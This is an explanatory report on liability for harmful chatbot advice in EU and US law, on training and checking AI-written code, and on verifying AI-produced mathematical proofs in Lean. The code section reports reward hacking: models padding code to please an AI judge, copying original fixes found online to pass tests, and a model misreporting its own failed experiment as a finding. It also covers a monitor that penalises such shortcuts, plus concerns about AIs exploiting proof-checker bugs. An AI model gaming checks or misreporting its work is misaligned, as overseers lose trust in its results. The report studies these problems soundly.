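The directive covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes would not be enough to protect its developer. The developer also cannot exclude liability in its terms of use.

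The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose the evidence it has. The court can make the developer compile documents from its records and present them in an understandable form, but the court must protect trade secrets and keep the disclosure proportionate. The duty covers only evidence the developer already has, so a company that never tested its chatbot's advice on medicines would have no test results to disclose.

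The directive also lists situations in which the court must presume a defect or a causal link unless the developer disproves it.

| What has happened or what the claimant has shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
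| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption for excessively difficult cases is the one written with AI in mind. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, but under this presumption the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. For instance, if a court normally required 90 per cent certainty, a claimant whose evidence made a defect 60 per cent likely would lose, but could win with the presumption. The directive sets no percentages. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI works, or how its workings make their case hard to prove.

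To rebut the presumption, a developer has to investigate its own system, which it can do far more cheaply than a patient can. But the claimant still needs some evidence, and judges have wide discretion over what counts as excessively difficult. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, quotes Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, who called the provision a "loose cannon" because judges in different countries may use it in ways that are hard to foresee.

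### Which losses count

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for the destruction of private data and for damage to property, unless they use the property only for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may.

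The directive does not cover financial loss, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots about. An investor who loses savings to a faulty program cannot use it, and neither could a passenger who, like Jake Moffatt, bought the wrong ticket because of a chatbot. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money.

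In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue under national laws on carelessness. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that it would have harmonised the rules on disclosure and proof in those cases. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). People whose losses fall outside the product liability directive therefore still depend on national rules, which differ between countries.

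Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do before and after they release a system, so it only partly settles who compensates a victim.

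### A wrong dose

Suppose a woman in Cologne has toothache and asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets she can take in a day. The chatbot answers with a number that is twice the maximum on the packet's leaflet. She follows the advice for a week, damages her liver and sues the developer, which launched the chatbot in January 2027.

The directive covers her kind of injury, and she can claim her medical costs and lost wages. Her chat log proves what the chatbot told her. She can also ask for the developer's tests of dosage questions and its records of similar complaints.

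It is harder to say whether one wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, thinks a court can ask whether the software poses a risk that people may reasonably expect it not to pose, without examining the code. But the institute warns that errors in software are largely unavoidable and that people are not legally entitled to absolute safety.

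The developer might show that its chatbot answers 9,999 of every 10,000 dosage questions correctly. The woman could reply with the directive's own example of an obvious malfunction, an exploding glass bottle, for which the bottler is liable however many other bottles stay intact. The developer could answer that the exploding bottle differs from the others, while every user has the same chatbot, so a rare error is more like a medicine's rare side effect. The bottle seems the better comparison here, because the correct dose is well known and the developer could easily have tested whether the chatbot gives it. If doctors disagreed about the answer, the medicine would be the better comparison.

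A developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. This defence is of little use for a wrong paracetamol dose, but it could matter much more for outputs that even experts cannot yet check. Member states may abolish it for particular kinds of product.

Liver damage is typical of a paracetamol overdose, so once the woman has proved a defect, the court should presume that the defect caused the damage. The developer would probably object that she chose to take the tablets. The directive does not settle how far a person's own decision breaks the causal link, and the European Law Institute expects the answer to vary between national laws. The institute cites an earlier proposal to treat people's foreseeable reactions, including automation bias, as part of how the software operates.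 The objection would be weak under that proposal, because people who ask how much of a drug to take usually intend to take it.

The developer's best argument is that she could have checked the dose in the leaflet in a minute. A court may reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. If it valued her loss at €40,000 and assigned her a quarter of the blame, she would receive €30,000, though the directive contains no scale for such reductions. She would have a better case if she had asked about combining two medicines and no leaflet covered the combination. If a pharmacist had confirmed the wrong dose, the developer would still owe her the same amount, because under the directive a third party's mistake does not count against the victim.

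### Is advice a product or information?

The woman can use the directive only if her claim concerns a product. According to Recital 13, one of the directive's numbered introductory and explanatory paragraphs, AI systems are software and therefore products, but information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, had already considered harmful advice in a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It reasoned that the advice was a service, that the newspaper was only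 its medium, and that the mistake concerned the use of horseradish, not the newspaper. The publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable, but the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

AI companies could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, as Bertuzzi noted before the directive became law. The European Law Institute answers this argument with three versions of the horseradish case. If a social media platform's AI displays another user's mistaken post unchanged, the mistake is mere information. If the AI writes the recipe itself from several sources and gets the time wrong, the platform is liable for a defective product. The platform can also be liable if the AI finds several correct recipes and one wrong one, but shows only the wrong one because of faulty training.

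The directive does not generally cover services, so the institute also has to distinguish a product from a service that uses one. It asks who chose the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts and who first reviews the output. Someone who consults a chatbot at home does all of this, so the chatbot is a product. When a hospital runs a patient's scan through an AI, the hospital is the user and is providing a service. The AI's developer can still be liable for the product.

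These are proposals, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU. The institute has the better argument for answers that a chatbot composes. Producing answers is a chatbot's main function, whereas a newspaper can function without a horseradish column, so a court could hardly judge a chatbot's safety without looking at its answers. The argument is weaker when a chatbot copies a wrong dose word for word from a website. The developer might then escape liability even though the injury is the same, and the patient would need the developer's records to find out where the dose came from.

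American courts faced a similar question in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had distributed the book in the United States but had not written or edited it. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for Putnam, holding that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and that a publisher has no general duty to check whether its books are accurate.

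The court distinguished the mushroom guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both the chart and the book, since people use it as a tool and it produces text.

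More recent American rulings have also left the question partly open. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. It treated the company's chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about the app's design, not claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. A claim over a wrong dose could be either kind, depending on whether the claimant objects to the sentence that gave the dose or to the lack of safeguards that let it through. The European Law Institute notes that many American suits over chatbots and social media end in settlements, which keep higher courts from deciding such points.

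### Who should pay?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers' duty to check their citations fits this principle well. The paracetamol case is less clear, because one user can read a leaflet in a minute. But a million users doing so would spend nearly 17,000 hours on a check that the developer could largely make once, by testing common dosage questions before release.

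Calabresi's principle is hard to apply when neither the user nor the developer can find the error at a reasonable cost. There is still a case for making the developer pay, because it can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, while the loss could ruin a single victim.

Others would make the developer pay because it profits from the product. In a speech reported by Stanciuc, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compares harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The directive partly follows the profit argument by exempting free, open-source software that is not supplied commercially, even though it can cause the same injuries. However, users also benefit from chatbots, and they could lose medical as well as legal answers if developers had to pay for every mistake.

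It can also seem fair to hold the person who acts on the advice responsible, since they know the circumstances and can reject the advice. This reasoning is strongest when the person can judge the advice. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the human in an automated system may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, though, the human protects the system and its maker. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to take over from an autopilot that usually left them little to do.

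The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would make professionals responsible for checking AI outputs. It would protect a developer from most civil suits over errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documents describing how the system works, how it performs and where it fails. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

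Other senators want to make AI companies more liable. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan proposal for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models or when AI agents carry out cyberattacks.

The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the paracetamol example, because the patient used the chatbot without a professional. The Act differs most from the EU directive in hospital cases. Suppose an AI wrongly classifies a tumour as harmless and a doctor accepts the result. Under the directive, a patient who shows that the AI was defective can claim the full loss from its developer, even if the doctor was also careless. Under the RISE Act, the patient would usually have to sue the doctor or the hospital.

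The American bill makes sense if disclosure lets doctors catch the AI's errors. A doctor can learn from a document that reports an average error rate when to be suspicious, but not whether the scan on the screen is one of the errors. A doctor who has to reread every scan to find out loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest how ordinary people would judge these doctors. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged doctors more favourably if they had followed the advice. When it recommended unusual treatment, participants did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting the advice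 and giving standard treatment.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 per cent sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had also missed it, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist, so the disclosures that the RISE Act requires might help doctors in court even if those disclosures did not help them read the scan.

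Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and, unlike a real jury, did not hear experts or deliberate. They knew that the patient had come to harm, which makes any decision look worse. If real juries react the same way, a doctor who disagrees with an AI takes a greater legal risk than one who agrees with it, and so has a reason to defer to it even when it is wrong.

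## AI-written code: training on tests and the limits of human review

Programmers can often have a computer check AI-written code, whereas a doctor who suspects that an AI has misread a scan has to reread the scan. Programmers write tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with the correct one. A test for a function that adds 20 per cent sales tax might enter a price of $50 and fail unless the answer is $60. Writing tests takes work, but anyone can then rerun them in seconds. AI developers use tests to train models as well as to check the code the models write.

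### How tests become a training signal

Much of the training material comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer who fixes a bug there submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes how to turn a merged pull request into an exercise. Software separates the repair from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one.

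The model then reads a description of the bug and tries to fix it. Reinforcement learning rewards an attempt only if it passes the tests. Nobody has to read the code, so the developer can run a huge number of attempts.

Jason Wei generalizes from this kind of training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify, and software tests meet most of them.

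| Condition | What it requires | Do software tests meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes for a wrong total, less so for readable code |
| Speed | A check takes seconds | Usually for small programs |
| Scalability | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes, with enough computers |
| Low noise | The verdict closely matches the solution's quality | Only if the tests cover what matters |
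| Continuous reward | The check can rank solutions | One test gives only pass or fail, but an average over many gives a graded score |

These conditions matter because a model learns from each attempt that receives a score, so a check that takes a second allows far more learning than one that takes a year. One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven equal small ones, the kind of problem that Google's AlphaEvolve system works on by guessing and checking. But it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people. Even code can be slow to check. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running the tests as an important bottleneck in training agents on long tasks.

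Results on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, fit the law. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that AI tools went from solving 4.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues, to 71.7 per cent in a year. Wei also points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. But hard-to-grade benchmarks rarely become popular, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

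The research group Epoch AI provides a better comparison because it graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

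*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that, in an October round with earlier models, AI did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, as the law predicts. For instance, in a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The code had run without trouble, and someone had to understand the experiment to see that the result was worthless.

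This is modest support for the law, because the October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and clearly defined tasks may be easier for AI for other reasons. The scores also understate what AI can do at Epoch, because the researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

How checkable a task looks also depends on how good the attempts are. In an informal test, twelve models released over about three years each tried three times to reproduce a published machine learning experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed a pass/fail check of whether the code reproduced the experiment, but scores on a checklist of 14 requirements improved from GPT-3.5 onwards. The earliest attempts were so poor that a check could hardly have ranked them, so the task would have looked unsuitable for this kind of training.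 The result suggests that some tasks that look uncheckable now will become trainable once models get them partly right, although one task is weak evidence and someone who understood the experiment had to write the checklist.

### What tests miss

According to *The Verification Horizon*, a check that developers use for training should be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable check is practical to run on every attempt. A faithful check passes only code the user would have wanted. A robust check keeps working after a model has learned to exploit its weaknesses. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but nobody could hire enough of them to grade every attempt.

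AI judges can assess more of what the user wants than tests do, and they cost little to run, but models learn to exploit them. When the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages and based its reward on the pages' source code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code because length raised its score. The team avoided this by having software click through each page in a browser and basing the score on what happened.

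Code often passes tests even though an experienced programmer would reject it. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or did not fix the bug.

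The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also turned down about 32 per cent of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before, so a maintainer's opinion is a noisy check too. The AI models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to criticism and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The study is good evidence that a pass rate overstates how much code is ready to use, but it is a poor guide to how good today's models are.

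The tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to the original benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct code. Others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if only 70 per cent are sound, they passed broken tasks equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

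Faulty tests do more damage in training, where the model learns from every wrong test result. The Qwen team found exercises whose instructions referred to private Slack discussions, and one kind of test that required the code to reproduce a typo. The team used an AI judge to filter out exercises with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Training on the rest improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

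Even a good test can reward the wrong behaviour, because it checks only the finished code. A model that finds the original pull request online and copies the fix will pass. In the Qwen team's training data, the model retrieved the solution this way in 4.3 per cent of attempts. Of those attempts, 72 per cent passed, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts. Each pass earned the full reward, so training encouraged the model to look for the answer.

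In the team's main experiment, a monitor checked the record of each attempt, including commands run, files opened and websites visited, and reduced the reward if it found a known shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts for shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The team then compared a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it on three sets of coding problems. The third row below is the sum of the first two.

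| Average share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Used a known shortcut, whether or not the code passed | 37.8% | 1.3% |

The monitored model solved 50% more problems without shortcuts, but its overall pass rate was lower. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that relied more on shortcuts.

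The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The same monitor trained the model and scored it, so the 0.6 per cent excludes any shortcut the monitor missed, and training rewarded the model for finding such shortcuts. The unmonitored model might also have solved some problems on its own if it had not found the answers first. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed check will stay reliable as models improve, and that developers have to keep improving the checks.

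### More code than people can review

In most software companies, a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. This review can catch what the tests miss, but it takes time, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code that needs it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

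The researchers compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, and estimate that a developer's own use of it raised output by about half. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time. Better models or AI reviewers may have caused some of it, but the researchers can't tell how much from the data.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it now had 310. People reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

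The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This does not prove that reviewers became careless, because someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully. But a reviewer with twice as many changes to read and no more time will probably read some of them less closely.

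Reviewers treated AI-written changes no more leniently than others. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review. By the end of the study, about 90 per cent of the company's changes were labelled AI-written, so a decline in reviewing still affected mostly AI-written code.

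The company did not limit its spending on AI tools and was unusually keen on them, so others may not see the same change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the difference, which suggests that a few very productive accounts were responsible for it.

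### What reverted changes can reveal

At He's company, the share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, previously merged changes fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to rise if reviewers were missing more errors. Developers also did not seem to spend more time repairing AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

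This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If AI had filled the product with code that crashed at once, somebody would have noticed and removed it. It says much less about errors that nobody has found, because programmers can undo only the mistakes they know about. The revert rate is roughly

revert rate = error rate × share of errors that someone finds and undoes.

If 4 in 100 changes contain a serious error and programmers find and undo half of those, they revert 2 changes in 100. If errors double to 8 in 100 but they find and undo only a quarter, they still revert 2. A steady revert rate is therefore evidence of stable quality only if errors are as likely to be found as before. At this company, fewer people were reading the code, which would tend to lower the share of errors found, but AI reviewers were reading much more of it, which could raise that share.

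Instead of reverting a faulty change, programmers often correct it with a new one. At the company's level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer was 2.6 times what it would otherwise have been, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes, which would be a benefit of AI, or new mistakes made by AI, which would be a harm.

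Some errors take longer to appear than the study lasted. A security hole may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and badly organised code makes later changes harder without failing a test. Records of outages, security incidents and the time later changes take would measure these problems better than reverts do, but the researchers did not have them.

### Does the cost of checking limit growth?

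AI tools have so far increased coding activity much more than the amount of finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity, measured by saved changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases (versions that developers publish for others to use) rose by 30 per cent.

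The researchers' explanation is that AI speeds up one part of the work and people remain the weak link in the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Put into the standard formula economists use for combining two inputs, and with equal weights for simplicity, that figure gives

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

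where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort. If all three start at 1 and AI effort rises by 180 per cent, output rises by 24 per cent. Without more human effort, even unlimited AI effort could never raise output by more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula shows how a huge gain in coding can turn into a small gain in software.

Checking is probably part of that human effort, but so are deciding what to build and persuading people to use it. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Better checking would not help much if few people wanted the new apps.

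Catalini and colleagues make checking central to their model of the economy. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computers improve and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. AI can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. They call the difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the measurability gap. In their model, economic growth depends on the share of AI's work that people can verify, because the rest may only look useful.

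A company in this position can hold back work until someone has checked it, or release it unchecked. Competition favours releasing it, since the company gets the benefit immediately while the harm may come years later or fall on someone else. Murray quotes Catalini's warning that companies which don't invest in verification are "accumulating hidden risk". The paper predicts that profits will go to firms that can check AI's work and accept liability for its mistakes, and that people who can do this checking will be in short supply, because experts learn by doing the junior work that AI is taking over.

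AI can also make code easier to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used AI to understand other people's changes or to guide their review. At He's company, AI was reviewing most of the code within months. OpenAI says that AI made the faults in SWE-Bench Pro much easier to find than they would have been shortly before. If AI reviewers improve as fast as AI programmers, the gap that Catalini and colleagues predict might never open.

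But the evidence on whether inexpensive checks find the errors is less encouraging. OpenAI had each suspect task examined both by AI agents under a researcher's supervision and by five experienced engineers. In 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, the engineers' most common criticism was that the tests checked too little, a fault that lets wrong code pass. The agents' review reached that verdict in 4.1 per cent. The engineers may have been too strict in some cases, but the comparison suggests that a company relying on the agents alone would miss many of these faults.

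An AI reviewer may also share the programmer's blind spots, which is why Catalini and colleagues call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. AI reviewers also create some work. In the *Level Up!* survey, 89 per cent of developers said they check whether an AI's comments on a change are valid.

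The objection is strongest for faults that show up when the code runs, because an AI reviewer can write and run a new test, then show the result to a person, who can quickly confirm the fault. It is weaker when the question is what the user wanted. An AI reviewer usually has the same incomplete instructions as the AI that wrote the code. If those instructions leave out an important requirement, neither AI has the information to detect the omission, so someone still has to decide what the software should do.

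Companies could estimate how well AI reviewers work by asking senior engineers to examine a random sample of the changes that only an AI had approved and count the serious errors. The engineers would need days to examine a large sample and would miss some errors themselves, but the result would be far more informative than a flat revert rate.

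## AI-written mathematical proofs: when a computer can do the checking

Tests check a program on the inputs somebody thought to try, but a mathematical proof has to cover every case, and one bad step can ruin it. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that checking an important proof usually takes months. In 2026 AI settled several famous problems, and people confirmed the answers in very different ways.

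| Problem | What the AI proof showed | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture, May | False: points in a plane can have more pairs exactly one unit apart than Paul Erdős thought | Nine mathematicians read the proof and rewrote it |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | False in three or more dimensions | A short calculation |
| 3SUM hypothesis, October | False: a computer can look for three numbers in a list that add up to zero faster than researchers thought possible | Two experts simplified the proof and put their names to it |
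| Unique Games Conjecture, October | True: for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is at least as hard as any problem in NP | The proof came with a formal version that a computer can check |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | True: the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers all lie on one line | Computers checked a formal proof that had no written version |

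The Jacobian counterexample was the easiest to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn, say, three numbers into three others. The conjecture is that if a determinant calculated from the formulas' derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can recover the original numbers. Terence Tao's post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, sets out a counterexample found with the AI model Fable. One of its three formulas is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. The point (0, 0, −1/4) gives 0, and so does (1, −3/2, 13/2), because 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Each of the other two formulas also gives the same result at both points, so the original numbers can't be recovered from the results. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes only routine algebra.

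No short calculation could confirm the unit distance result. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues prove that some sets of n points have at least n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart. In their worked example, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the effect appears only in sets far too large to draw or count, and the nine mathematicians had to follow the argument instead. One of them, Will Sawin, realised that a single prime number could replace the many that the AI had used. Rebuilding a proof like this is a better check than reading it, because the new version does not depend on every step of the old one. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later produced a formal version that takes two older theorems as given. Those two were compared with the published sources by hand.

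An internal Anthropic model produced the 3SUM proof. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) simplified and strengthened it. They took responsibility for the result by signing the paper, much as a lawyer does by signing a filing. Readers who cannot follow the argument can rely on the authors' reputations, although few AI proofs will attract two leading experts.

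### What Lean checks

OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. To use Lean, someone states the theorem in code, defining every term exactly, and then writes the proof in code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones, the definitions and a few axioms, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Under the verifier's law, such a quick and exact verdict also makes a good training signal.

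On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers answered all four for Alpöge's proof within about a day.

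| Question | How volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

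The comparison in the third row is necessary because code can appear to prove a theorem when it has actually redefined one of the terms. The fourth question became more urgent in 2026. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel, and that people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

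Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to run the checks listed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude therefore helped both to write the proof and to check it. The verdict came from separate programs that anyone can run, and other people got the same results, so the check was more independent than that of the user who asked ChatGPT whether the invented case *Carr v. Gateway* was real.

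These programs need a powerful computer. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes but needs about 50 gigabytes of memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to a larger one.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard gives a Lean version that leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and probably discover the mistake.

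A mistake that makes the statement true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone writes: "For all positive a, b and c, there is an n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." This sounds similar, but it requires only one suitable exponent for each choice of numbers, whereas Fermat's theorem covers every exponent. The proof is short. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so

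a⁴ + b⁴ < c × a³ + c × b³ = c⁴,

and n = 4 works. Lean would accept a proof along these lines, even though Fermat's theorem took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove.

Something similar can happen when a company publishes code alongside a paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Buzzard found that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

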